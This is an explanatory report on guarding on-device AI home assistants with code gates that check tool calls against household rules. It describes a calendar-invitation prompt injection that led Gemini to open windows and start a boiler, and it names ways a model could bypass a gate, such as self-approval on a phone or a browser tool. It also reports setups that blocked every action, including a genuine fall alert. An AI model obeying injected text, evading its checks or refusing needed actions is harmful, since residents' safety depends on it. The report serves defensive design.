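# Enforcing household rules on an on-device AI assistant that controls locks, heating and lights

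## How a home assistant turns a request into a device action

A home assistant is software that carries out spoken or typed requests by operating household devices such as lights, heating and door locks. Older assistants compare the request with sentence patterns that programmers wrote in advance. Newer ones pass it to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and can interpret phrasings that match no prewritten pattern. Home Assistant, an open-source platform for running a smart home on one's own hardware, first let language models control devices in June 2024. According to the platform's *AI agents for the smart home*, only cloud models from Google and OpenAI could do this at the time. Residents could chat with a model running on a computer at home, but that model could not yet control devices.

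Local control has since become a commercial product. In *Ugreen's new smart home ecosystem is built around local AI hubs*, Miller (2026) reported on three home hubs that run their AI without the cloud, the most expensive of which costs $20,000. In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) ran an assistant on a much cheaper computer, in the £200 to £300 range.

A home assistant's mistakes can be a nuisance, such as turning on a lamp, or much more serious, such as unlocking the front door. Residents therefore want household rules, which are limits on device actions that they register with the system. It is difficult to know which of these rules can be guaranteed by code outside the model and which still depend on the judgement of the model or a person.

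### One request, step by step

Suppose a resident enters the hallway at 6:30 p.m. and says, "make it warmer and let Sam in." The microphone is already on, but most of the system is idle. *Homebot* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a small local program listens for the wake word, and full speech recognition starts only after a match.

Speech recognition turns the sound into text. According to Home Assistant's *Set up a fully local voice assistant*, the general-purpose recogniser Whisper takes about eight seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, and under a second on a small Intel PC. Another recogniser, Speech-to-Phrase, takes less than a second even on the Raspberry Pi, but it transcribes only predefined commands, which probably don't include "let Sam in". The prototype in *DESAMO* (2025) skips the text and feeds the recording into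 a model that accepts audio, which leaves no transcript to check afterwards unless the system makes one separately.

The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Other software carries out the call, as *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) describes for models on phones.

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, published the prompts of a working system, Wactorz, which controls buildings through Home Assistant. Wactorz would use a model twice here. The first time, the model sorts the request into one of four classes, such as immediate device control or a standing automation. The second time, it receives the request along with the identifier and name of every device in the home, and has to return a list of actions. In Wactorz's format, a suitable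 answer to the hallway request would be:

```
[
  {"domain": "climate", "service": "set_temperature",
   "entity_id": "climate.hallway",
   "service_data": {"temperature": 22}},
  {"domain": "lock", "service": "unlock",
   "entity_id": "lock.front_door",
   "service_data": {}}
]
```

The resident mentioned neither 22 °C nor a lock. The model filled in both, and systems differ in how much of this they permit, so the same request could lead to a setting of 22 °C, a clarifying question or no action. Lim and colleagues distinguish direct, indirect and ambiguous commands. Their assistant uses the state of the devices to interpret an indirect command such as "The room is too hot", but checks with the resident before acting on an ambiguous one such as "I want to relax". Under the test prompt in *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for household agents, the model must act if only one reading fits and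 otherwise ask one clarifying question. Under Wactorz's prompt, the model must return an empty list when a request is ambiguous.

Ordinary software in Homebot then checks that the named tool exists, checks the arguments against a schema (a description of which arguments a tool takes, and of what type), runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which may make another call. The loop ends when the model answers without a call, or after 200 rounds by default. Meanwhile, the thermostat changes its target or the bolt turns, and the assistant speaks its reply. The schema check catches garbled calls but has little to do with permission. For example, if the schema only requires the target temperature to be a number, both 22 and 40 pass.

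### What changes when the model runs at home

An on-device model runs on hardware in the home or on a resident's phone rather than on a company's servers. The hardware and the models vary widely. *Extending FunctionGemma* concerns a model with 270 million parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), which is small enough to run on a phone. Lim and colleagues used a model with 3 billion. Kasnesis and colleagues tested local models with up to 26 billion on a machine with 128 GB of memory, and the smaller models chose device actions much less reliably than the larger ones. Home Assistant's developers built their interface for models on the platform's smallest set of commands, partly with small models in mind.

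Local models can also be slow. In tests by Kasnesis and colleagues, they took between 2.1 and 14.0 seconds on average to produce a device call, while two hosted models took 2.5 and 3.2 seconds, including internet delay. The long prompt, which lists every device in the building, probably accounts for much of the local models' delay.

An on-device assistant keeps working when the internet connection fails, so its safeguards must too. If approval requests reach a resident's phone only through a company's notification service, an outage blocks them, and the system must then treat the lack of a reply as a refusal.

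A company that hosts a model can inspect the model's calls, block some of them, and fix a bad safeguard for every customer at once. An on-device model's calls reach the lock without passing through a company server, so the hub has to do any checking. The rules and logs also stay in the home. This helps privacy, because the logs record a family's movements, including who unlocked which door and when, but anyone with the administrator's password can access both the rules and the logs.

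Some assistants sold as local run only partly on the device. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists both voice agents that run entirely on the device and hybrids that send harder requests to a remote model. For a hybrid, the points about outages and privacy apply only to requests handled locally.

### The example household and its four rules

Take a household of two adults and a twelve-year-old, with guests now and then. It has a smart lock on the front door, one thermostat, lights in every room, and an assistant that runs on a hub in the hallway. The adults have registered four rules:

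- Rule A: The assistant never unlocks the front door between 22:00 and 06:00.
- Rule B: The heating target stays between 16 and 23 °C.
- Rule C: The assistant unlocks the front door only within two minutes of an adult's confirmation on that adult's phone.
- Rule D: Guests may operate lights but not locks or heating.

Checking Rule A requires only the call and a clock. Rule B requires the number in the call and, if the call specifies a relative change, such as two degrees more, the current target temperature. Rule C requires a record of which adult confirmed, on which phone, and when.

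Under Rule C, a confirmation is a resident's approval of one specific action, given through a channel the model cannot operate. A spoken "yes" that reaches the system only through the model does not qualify. AdaHome nearly meets this rule. It seeks approval for ambiguous commands, which Lim and colleagues present as a safeguard for unlocking doors, but a model decides which commands are ambiguous, so a plainly worded "unlock the front door" could be carried out without approval.

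Rule D is the hardest to check because it depends on who is speaking. Homebot can compare speech with samples that family members have recorded, and it labels the speaker a guest if no sample is similar enough. If the owner sets the similarity threshold low, some guests pass as residents, but a high threshold may stop a resident with a cold from controlling the heating. Ye and colleagues use the label to adapt the assistant to each family member, where mistakes matter less than in deciding who may open the door.

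### The gate

A gate is software outside the model that inspects every tool call before it runs. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, define such a check as a function for agents that work with files and programs. Put in household terms, it is:

```
gate(tool, arguments, home state, rules) → allow, ask or deny
```

Home state here includes the time, the present heating target, the identified speaker and any recent confirmation. "Allow" sends the call on to the device and "deny" stops it. "Ask" holds it until a resident confirms or the time runs out. The permitted scope is the set of calls that the rules allow in the present circumstances, and a call that the rules do not allow is an out-of-scope call. For the hallway request the gate would answer as follows:

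| Who asks, and when | Set heating to 22 °C | Unlock front door |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, 18:30 | allow | ask (Rule C) |
| Adult, 23:15 | allow | deny (Rule A) |
| Guest, 18:30 | deny (Rule D) | deny (Rule D) |
| Adult, 18:30, but the model writes 26 instead of 22 | deny (Rule B) | ask (Rule C) |

The gate evaluates each call separately, so the heating call doesn't have to wait for the door call. If an adult taps "confirm" at 18:31, the unlock may run until 18:33.

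At 23:15 two rules apply to the same call. Rule C alone would lead to a question, but Rule A forbids the unlock, so the gate has to apply prohibitions first. Agentao checks fixed safety prohibitions, then restrictions on the current task, then the owner's rules, in roughly that order. Among the owner's rules, the first match decides. If nothing matches, the call goes ahead unless the tool itself requires confirmation. For a lock, a household might well prefer to block calls that match no rule.

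A gate can't decide whether to allow a tool call from the tool's name alone. In the copy of Home Assistant's source code on sudo.is, the general command "turn off" unlocks a door when its target is a lock, so a gate that treated "turn off" as a harmless lighting command would allow it to unlock a door at midnight. According to Home Assistant's *Built-in intents*, such a command can also name an area instead of a device, so the gate has to work out which devices the area contains.

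The basic reason not to let the model apply the rules itself is that an outsider's sentence can work as an order. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, and it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C recommends constraining what the system can do with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same input.

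The gate must be in separate code that the model cannot alter. *Agenra* (2026), a monitor for tool calls, lets the agent request actions but not change the policy or issue approvals. This restriction matters most when the model runs on an adult's phone. If the model can also press buttons in other apps there, it could confirm its own request to unlock the door, which would make Rule C ineffective.

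The gate also has to cover every route to the device. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where software dispatches tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. Homes have several such gaps:

- Home Assistant's *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* (2025) describes a setting that tries each command with the built-in sentence matcher before sending it to a language model. A gate attached to the model would miss every unlock that the matcher handles.
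- Wactorz can turn a request into a schedule. A gate that checked only the request, at 18:30, could pass a timer that unlocks the door at 23:00.
- Homebot has an optional tool that operates a web browser. If the lock's maker offers a web page with an unlock button, a model could reach the lock through a call that looks like browsing.

The safest position is thus close to the device, where all these routes meet.

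### Where a rule can live

A rule can be placed in the gate, the prompt, the exposure list or the device itself. The prompt is the easiest place to add one. Residents can write almost anything there in plain language, including wishes that no program could test, but the rule only influences the model. The exposure list determines which devices the model can see and control. Removing the front door from it satisfies Rule A completely, but also prevents the assistant from unlocking the door for Sam at noon. A thermostat whose own settings cap the target at 23 °C enforces the upper half of Rule B against the assistant, a phone app and manual changes at the dial, which a gate in the assistant cannot do. However, the thermostat cannot distinguish guests from residents.

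### How out-of-scope calls arise

The simplest cause of a forbidden call is misunderstanding. If a resident says "make it warmer" and the model writes a call to set the heating to 26 °C, the call breaks Rule B even though nobody wanted anything forbidden.

Sometimes the model supplies a device or value that does not fit the home. For example, a resident might ask the assistant to unlock the garden door, which has no smart lock, and the model might return a call to unlock the front door. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) described models operating the wrong device when an instruction named one that did not exist. Kasnesis and colleagues later found that the models they tested made 70 calls in response to requests for absent devices, and 53 of those calls named a device that the building did have. Checking that a device exists would have stopped only the other 17. Wactorz's prompt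 expressly forbids substituting another device for an absent one.

Prompt injection is text or speech from someone other than the user that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a resident might ask the assistant to read a recipe aloud from a web page that contains a hidden instruction to unlock the front door.

The remaining cause is a speaker without authority. For example, a guest asks for 22 °C, and the model correctly interprets the request and writes a matching call that only Rule D forbids. Wang and colleagues stress that hearing an instruction does not establish who gave it, whether it was meant for the assistant, or whether the speaker had the right to give it.

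The gate does not need to determine which of these has happened, because it checks the call and not the reason for it. It therefore also allows any mistake that breaks no rule. If a resident asks for more warmth and the model sets the heating to 17 °C, all four rules permit the call, and the house gets colder. The gate also cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote, a limit that *Agenra* states for its own monitor. The twelve-year-old is a resident, so Rules A to D allow the child to set the heating to 23 °C at three in the morning.

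## Commands that did not come from the resident: a calendar invitation and a television

A home assistant can pick up words that no resident meant as a command, such as text in a message from an outsider or speech from a television in the same room. Two studies tested assistants on such words, one with a deliberate attack and the other with everyday scenes.

### The calendar invitation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant, which all run on Google's Gemini family of language models. These assistants can read a user's email and calendar, and the mobile app can also operate home devices through Google Home. All three rely on Google's servers, but an on-device model that reads the family calendar faces the same kind of attack.

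The researchers sent a calendar invitation to their own account and then asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini treated the event text as an instruction. In separate demonstrations, it opened a window, started a boiler and switched on lights without the user's request. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which the lights in a Tel Aviv flat went out, the shutters over four windows rolled up, and the boiler came on.

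An attacker needed only a laptop and the victim's email address. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the victim has responded. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default. They point out that some likely attackers, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend, are already known senders.

### How the researchers scored the risk

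The study assessed 14 threats, including the three home actions. Others included deleting calendar events, stealing emails and streaming video of the user. To compare them, the researchers adapted a car industry method for assessing cyber threats, which scores risk by combining impact with likelihood.

Impact has four scales (financial, operational, safety and privacy), each running from negligible to critical, and the highest of the four ratings counts. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. For the calendar attack, the study's descriptions give 3 for ordinary equipment, 2 for the skills of a computer science graduate, 3 for unlimited opportunity, 2 for needing the email address, 3 for less than a day's preparation, and 2 for relying on something users do often:

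```
likelihood = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5
```

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The score measures how easy the attack is, not how often it happens. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described such attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against.

The home actions received these ratings, with the reassessed risk in the last column:

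| Action | Safety impact | Privacy impact | Overall impact | Risk | Risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the window | severe | critical | critical | critical | medium |
| Start the boiler | moderate | negligible | moderate | high | low |
| Switch the lights | moderate | negligible | moderate | high | low |

Opening the window rates severe for safety because a burglar could then climb in. Turning on the boiler rates only moderate because its direct effect on the home is small and leads to nothing worse. It also has a minor financial impact, since a resident who is away may not notice for days that the boiler is running. The top safety rating is for threats to life, such as the hijacking of a moving car.

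The window is rated critical overall because of the privacy risk, since someone could photograph the residents inside. The difference between the two accounts matters for the safety rating. Raised shutters expose a room to a camera just as an open window does, but they don't let a burglar in if the window is shut. If Gemini moved only the shutters, the privacy rating still makes sense, but the severe safety rating seems too high for that flat.

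Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, though their list of ratings has 10 such threats out of 14, or 71%. The more important limitation is that nearly every attack has the same likelihood rating, so the ranking mostly reflects the researchers' judgement of how bad each outcome would be. A family with a newborn might reasonably rate an overheated bedroom higher than the researchers did.

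### Google's fixes and the reassessed risk

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In June, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five defences:

- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files
- reminders in the prompt to stick to the user's task
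- removal of suspicious links
- confirmation of risky actions
- notices telling users about attacks that the system has stopped

The classifiers and reminders depend on a model recognising or resisting the malicious text. Confirmation can work even when the model is fully misled, as long as ordinary code triggers the request.

In a statement that the researchers printed with their study, Google said it had extended confirmations to device control and had rerun the original attacks, along with many variations, to check the fixes. Google called the attack scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working.

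The study's lower risk figures are not a test of those fixes. Nassi and colleagues calculated them for a set of defences that they proposed themselves, which includes asking the user to confirm operations that involve outside data. They assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, a doctorate-level understanding of AI, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation. The six scores become:

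```
likelihood = (1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17
```

This is just within the "unlikely" category, because the next one begins at 1.2. If a single score were one point higher, the attack would be "moderately likely", and the window would pose a high risk instead of a medium one. The impact ratings do not change, because making the window harder to open does not make an open window less dangerous.

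SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* gives some reason to doubt the assumption about how hard the attack would become. It reports that researchers told Google in August 2025 that text in phone notifications could have a similar effect on home devices, and that Google fixed this in mid-November. Google had already announced its response to the calendar attack by then, so the first fixes evidently did not cover every way an outsider's text could reach the model.

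Google has since changed how it manages its defences. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that governs confirmations, link handling and which tools may run after others. Engineers can update these rules by changing the configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. Google also generates variants of known attacks, retrains its classifiers on them and trains Gemini to ignore embedded instructions. Gavish says the problem needs continuing work and reports that attacks now succeed less often, but gives no figures.

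The policy engine resembles a gate in that its rules don't depend on the model detecting an attack. But Gavish writes about office products such as Gmail and Docs, and the tests he describes simulate attacks on those. For home devices, a Google help page from April 2026 still listed lights, heating and window coverings among the things the Gemini app can control, though not unlocking doors, and warned that home controls are "for convenience only". The calls used in the Tel Aviv demonstration therefore remain available, and protection depends on detecting the attack or asking the user first.

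### Television speech, on-screen text and overheard talk

An assistant can act on words that weren't meant for it even without an attacker. A character in a film may say "turn off the lights", or one resident may ask another to do it. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants can tell such words from a real command.

The researchers scripted and recorded short scenes in a home with a smart speaker, smart lights, cameras and a television. At least five of them reviewed each clip, and all the reviewers had to agree on the right response. Of the 17 clips they scored, 14 needed no action. Seven of these showed speech meant for someone other than the assistant, and three showed television or on-screen content that resembled a command. Another three showed false health alarms, such as a yoga pose that looks like a fall, and one showed occupants with conflicting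 wishes. The three clips that needed action showed two clear commands and a real fall.

For each clip, the assistant received a proposed device action, such as turning off a light or sending an emergency alert, and chose whether to execute it, block it or ask the user. These options match the gate's allow, deny and ask, but here a model made the decision. If its output was invalid, the system asked the user.

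Zhang and colleagues measured two kinds of error separately:

```
unsafe-execution rate = actions executed when none was needed / 14
safe-completion rate  = actions executed when one was needed / 3
```

A good assistant scores low on the first and high on the second. In both, asking the user counts as not executing.

The study compared simple detectors with nine setups built on multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images or sound. Some setups used one model and others combined several, for instance by voting or by giving each a separate role. The table shows a selection, with the two trivial strategies at the top for comparison:

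| Setup | Acted when unneeded (of 14) | Acted when needed (of 3) | Asked (of 17) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always execute | 14 | 3 | 0 | 17.6% |
| Always block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 | 0 | 17.6% |
| Vision model, shortest prompt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 76.5% |
| Vision model with speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Audio-visual model with transcript | 0 | 0 | 17 | 5.9% |
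| Several models in specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| One model judging between two others | 1 | 1 | 3 | 64.7% |

Zhang and colleagues predicted, without running any detectors, that a simple conventional detector for wake words, posture or screen text would act on each of the 17 clips. Every clip contained a cue that one of these detectors would react to, so the result follows largely from the choice of scenes. The researchers acknowledge that a real detector would miss some events.

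Eight of the nine model setups carried out none of the three needed actions, and the ninth carried out one. Giving the vision model a transcript of the speech made it less safe, which the researchers attribute to transcription errors. This is a concern for home assistants, many of which give the model only a transcript.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

An assistant that blocks everything is right on 14 of the 17 clips, for an accuracy of 82%. The best-scoring model setup also blocked all 17 and so got the same score. An assistant can therefore have high accuracy without ever carrying out a command. In a real home, the share of audio that should be blocked is probably even larger, because a microphone picks up far more conversation than commands.

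Accuracy also counts asking as a mistake on almost every clip, so the audio-visual model in the table, which asked the user all 17 times, got credit for only one. Asking every time would be irritating, but it would not have opened or switched anything. The model's decisions were also unstable, changing on 16 of the 17 clips across five repeats of the test with different random seeds.

How a household should weigh the two errors depends on the device. If the assistant turns off a lamp because of a line in a film, someone can turn it back on. A resident might accept that now and then in exchange for lights that always respond, but few people would accept the front door unlocking for the same reason. A single caution setting for the whole house is therefore likely to be wrong for either the lamp or the lock.

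Google worked on both errors in its 2026 updates. In its April release notes, Google (2026) announced a version of Continued Conversation that keeps the microphone on for a few seconds after each reply, for everyone in the home, including guests. Residents no longer have to repeat the wake word, but background talk has more chances to reach the model. Google also promised better detection of household chatter in those notes, and more resistance to background speech in the June notes. McNeal (2026), in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*, reported fewer accidental activations later that month. By September the emphasis had moved to hearing commands, and Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms*, reported that the assistant had become better at picking them up over noise. None of these announcements includes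 an error rate, so it's hard to know whether reducing one error increased the other.

### The missed fall

All nine model setups failed to send an alert for the real fall. The vision model still blocked the alert when the researchers raised the number of video frames from 16 to 128, which increased the response time from 4.9 to 8.6 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using a physical sensor to detect falls and a model to filter out false alarms. This is risky on their own evidence, because a filter built from any of these setups would have cancelled the real alarm or held it back to ask a question. Such a model could safely add information to an alert, but it should not be able to stop one.

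The fall also shows that the default for an unanswered "ask" should depend on the action. If nobody replies, an unlock request should be refused, but an emergency alert should still go out, because someone who has fallen may be unconscious and unable to reply.

### The ideal router and the 17 clips

The simple detectors were right on the three clips that needed action, and the vision model was right on 13 of the other 14. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an ideal router, which always chose whichever was right, would score 16 out of 17, or 94.1%. They present this figure as an upper limit and did not build such a router.

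This calculation is not very informative, even as an upper limit. The detectors always act and the vision model never does, so a router that chooses between them has to work out whether the clip needs action, which is the original problem. A router that always chose correctly between the two trivial strategies at the top of the table would score 100%. The researchers may well be right that sensors and models should work together, but the calculation is weak evidence for that.

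The test is also very small. If the clips are independent, an assistant that carries out half of all genuine commands would miss all three genuine commands in one test out of eight. One that wrongly acts a tenth of the time would make no errors on the other 14 clips about 23% of the time. Only three clips contain television or on-screen content, which is too few to estimate how often a television would fool any of these models. The researchers wrote, acted and labelled the scenes themselves, and deliberately included pairs that are hard to tell apart.

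The results also depend on the choice of models. The vision model has 30 billion parameters and needs about 60 GB of graphics memory, far more than most home hubs have, while the audio-visual model has 7 billion parameters. Stronger models might do better, and smaller ones that fit on a cheap hub might do worse. The study still shows that a setup can look safe by refusing everything, so anyone who tests a home assistant should report both how often it obeys commands it should refuse and how often it refuses commands it should obey.

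### Working out who issued a command

Rule D depends on who is asking, and the two studies suggest that recognising a voice settles only part of that question.

In the calendar attack, an adult resident was speaking to the assistant, and a perfect voice check would have correctly reported that. The instruction to open the window came from someone else, through text that the assistant fetched while answering. Voice recognition also does little for overheard talk, where a resident who is allowed to control the lights is speaking to another person, or for on-screen text, which has no voice. It helps mainly with television speech, which should match no family member, but only if the hub checks each remark separately. If the hub identifies an adult at the wake word and applies that label to the whole conversation, a television that speaks during the next few seconds gets an adult's permissions.

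Reading the calendar is a tool call, so the gate can record that outside text has entered the conversation and require confirmation for every device action that follows. The code can do this without understanding the text. But because it can't tell whether a later call came from the resident or from the invitation, a resident who checks the day's appointments and then asks for more heat has to confirm that innocent request too.

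Speech in the room leaves no such record. The gate receives only the call that the model produced, so someone or something else has to judge whether the words were a command. Residents can avoid this problem for sensitive actions by starting them from a phone or a button.

### What Rules A to D would have limited

The table assumes that the model in the example household is completely misled and tries to carry out each harmful action, and that a gate works correctly and covers every route to the devices. The table includes unlocking a door, which neither study demonstrated, because Nassi and colleagues name it as something a burglar might want.

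| What the misled model does | Rule that applies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a window or shutters | none | goes ahead unless the gate blocks unlisted actions |
| Starts the boiler | B, if the thermostat controls the boiler | the heating target cannot exceed 23 °C |
| Switches lights | none | goes ahead |
| Unlocks the front door at 23:15 | A | denied |
| Unlocks the front door at 18:30 | C | waits for an adult's confirmation |
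| Raises the heating because of television speech | B, and D if the hub labels the voice a guest | capped, or denied |
| Ignores a fall | none | no alert |

Rule A gives the strongest protection because it checks the time of day, which doesn't depend on who spoke or how the model interpreted the command. Under Rule C, a misled model can only send a request to an adult's phone. An adult who is expecting Sam might approve it without thinking, and code can't prevent that.

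Rule B limits the boiler only if the assistant has to control it through the thermostat. If the boiler has its own smart switch, a "turn on" command contains no temperature for the gate to check, so the heating could run until someone noticed. The household could prevent this by removing the switch from the exposure list.

Rule D would not have blocked the command in the calendar invitation, because the person speaking was a resident. It blocks a television's commands to the locks and heating when voice recognition works, but it never blocks commands to the lights.

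The window is the most serious gap, because Nassi and colleagues gave it the highest risk rating of the three home actions and the household has no rule about it. A fifth rule requiring an adult's confirmation before the assistant opens any window or shutter would fix this, though an adult would have to tap the phone each morning. No similar rule would have helped the person who fell, because a gate can only stop or delay the calls that a model makes. A fall alarm therefore needs its own connection to a relative's phone that works whatever the assistant does.

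## Rules in the prompt compared with rules checked in code

The simplest way to give an assistant household rules is to write them into the prompt, the text the model receives with every request. The example household could paste in its four rules unchanged, and the model would often follow them.

Putting the rules in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them, because an odd phrasing or a hidden instruction can override them, and no other software catches the mistake. Testing helps but can't rule out such failures, since a model that refuses to unlock the door on a hundred evenings may still unlock it when someone words the request differently.

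In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) show how easily small local models ignore limits. They tested three models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on a home with two lights, a thermostat and a front door lock. The lights accepted a brightness from 0 to 100. When asked for 150%, the smallest model wrote a call for 150, the middle one for 120 and the largest for 100. All three should have reported an error. When asked to "secure the front door" for the night, the largest model unlocked the door and then locked it. The other two wrote malformed commands, which could have left the door unlocked.

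Masood and colleagues conclude that the software that runs the calls should enforce such limits. In their system, Trail, the model picks a room, device and operation from lists of what the home contains, so it can't name a device that isn't there. But when a resident asked for "a bit warmer" at 21 °C, Trail chose 26 °C. The thermostat accepts 26 °C but Rule B forbids it, so household rules need a separate check even when every call is valid.

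### What models refuse without being told

Models also learn some caution in training. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) measured how much by giving seven open models 400 harmful requests across 16 simulated sets of tools. Another model judged whether each agent complied. One set was a smart home with tools for setting devices, viewing cameras and unlocking doors. Its harmful requests included disabling carbon monoxide detectors and using leftover access to harass a former partner.

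The researchers made each request either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as turning on the living room lights. They also repeated the test with a general safety instruction in the prompt, which told the model to refuse requests that seemed harmful or unethical. The table shows how often five of the models behaved safely:

| Model | Start of session | After 20 tasks | Start, with safety instruction | After 20 tasks, with safety instruction |
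|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 57.8% | 14.8% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 61.9% | 60.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 72.5% | 68.9% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 67.4% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.6% | 94.8% |

The instruction clearly helps, but even the safest model complied with about one harmful request in twenty. These figures combine results from all 16 sets of tools, so the rate for the smart home alone could be higher or lower.

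The start of a session matters most in a home, where people tend to say the wake word, give one command and walk away. Sun and colleagues recommend having the agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before anyone uses it, and keeping those tasks in the conversation. On a slow home hub, the longer prompt would probably delay every reply.

This caution also covers few household rules. Disabling a carbon monoxide detector is dangerous in any home, but unlocking a front door at 23:00 is normal in most homes. It is wrong in this household only because of Rule A, so nothing would lead a model to refuse unless someone gives it the rule.

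### Silent violations

When a model breaks a rule, often no error appears. For example, if the model sends the lock a well-formed command that a rule forbids at 23:00, the bolt still turns and the assistant reports success. A call that breaks a rule but succeeds technically is a silent violation.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied such failures in simulated airline customer service. An agent handled 50 tasks, such as cancelling a booking or changing baggage, while another model played the customer. The agent's prompt contained the airline's policy, but the tools did not enforce it, so they processed forbidden cancellations like any others. The benchmark compared the final database with the correct one.

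The agent, using the cheap model GPT-4o mini, succeeded in 29.6% of 250 runs. In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The agent completed only 8% of tasks in all five attempts, so one success was weak evidence that it would succeed at the same task again.

The researchers then added four small gates, which checked:

- whether a booking qualified for cancellation
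- whether a baggage change followed the allowance
- whether a change altered the number of passengers
- whether the agent had read a record before changing it

A blocked call had no effect, and the agent received the reason for the block instead of a result. The success rate rose to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a repeat with 750 new runs.

Blocking some of the agent's actions helped it complete tasks here because a forbidden cancellation made the final database wrong, and the agent often had no way to repair it. A block left the booking intact and gave the agent another chance. Most of the improvement came from tasks where a gate had blocked something, on which success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

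In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, the agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs across several setups, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The gate used the booking record instead of the customer's claims, an advantage that no prompt can easily match. In a home, telling the assistant at 23:00 that it is only 21:00 might mislead a model, but it would not affect a check that reads the time from the clock.

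The problem remains with a stronger model. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, though Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once. They also did not try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt, which might have produced some of the same gain.

Running a rule as code means the gate applies it reliably, but doesn't make the rule correct. In the researchers' tests, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, but 40 of those were calls that the correct solution required.

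### Turning a written policy into checks

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand, which few households could do. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a compiler that turns a written policy into checks. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block when this condition holds". It must choose the condition from a fixed list that a person has prepared, and name the tools that the rule covers. It does this five times, and only candidates that win a majority survive.
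3. Code checks whether each candidate can work, and repairs or rejects it if not.
4. Code writes out the surviving rules, each with its original sentence, and a report of every repair and rejection.

The third step is essential. A shop's policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so the agent could never have used any of them. Rule C could go wrong in the same way if its compiled version also blocked the tool that sends the confirmation request to an adult's phone. When the researchers switched off all these checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could never have worked.

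The gate repeats most of the checks whenever it loads a rule file, so they also cover files edited by hand. The load-time check caught a rule from a larger commercial model that required identification from airline customers. The airline had no tool for this, so the rule would have blocked every call. But the check examines rules one at a time, so two rules that each pass can still block each other.

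A rule can also be enforced exactly as written but misstate the policy. A telephone company's policy said to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations that had ended well. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in them.

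The finished gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own words. If the model writes that the user has approved a transfer, the gate ignores it. The table shows what happened when an agent with 26 billion parameters worked with and without the gate:

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke a rule | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
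| Shop: changes that broke a rule | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Shop: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The figures for broken rules depend partly on how strictly the policy is read. If one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, the airline figure without the gate falls to 36.8%. The differences in tasks completed could be due to chance, although the airline gain becomes statistically clear when a task must succeed two, three or four times in a row.

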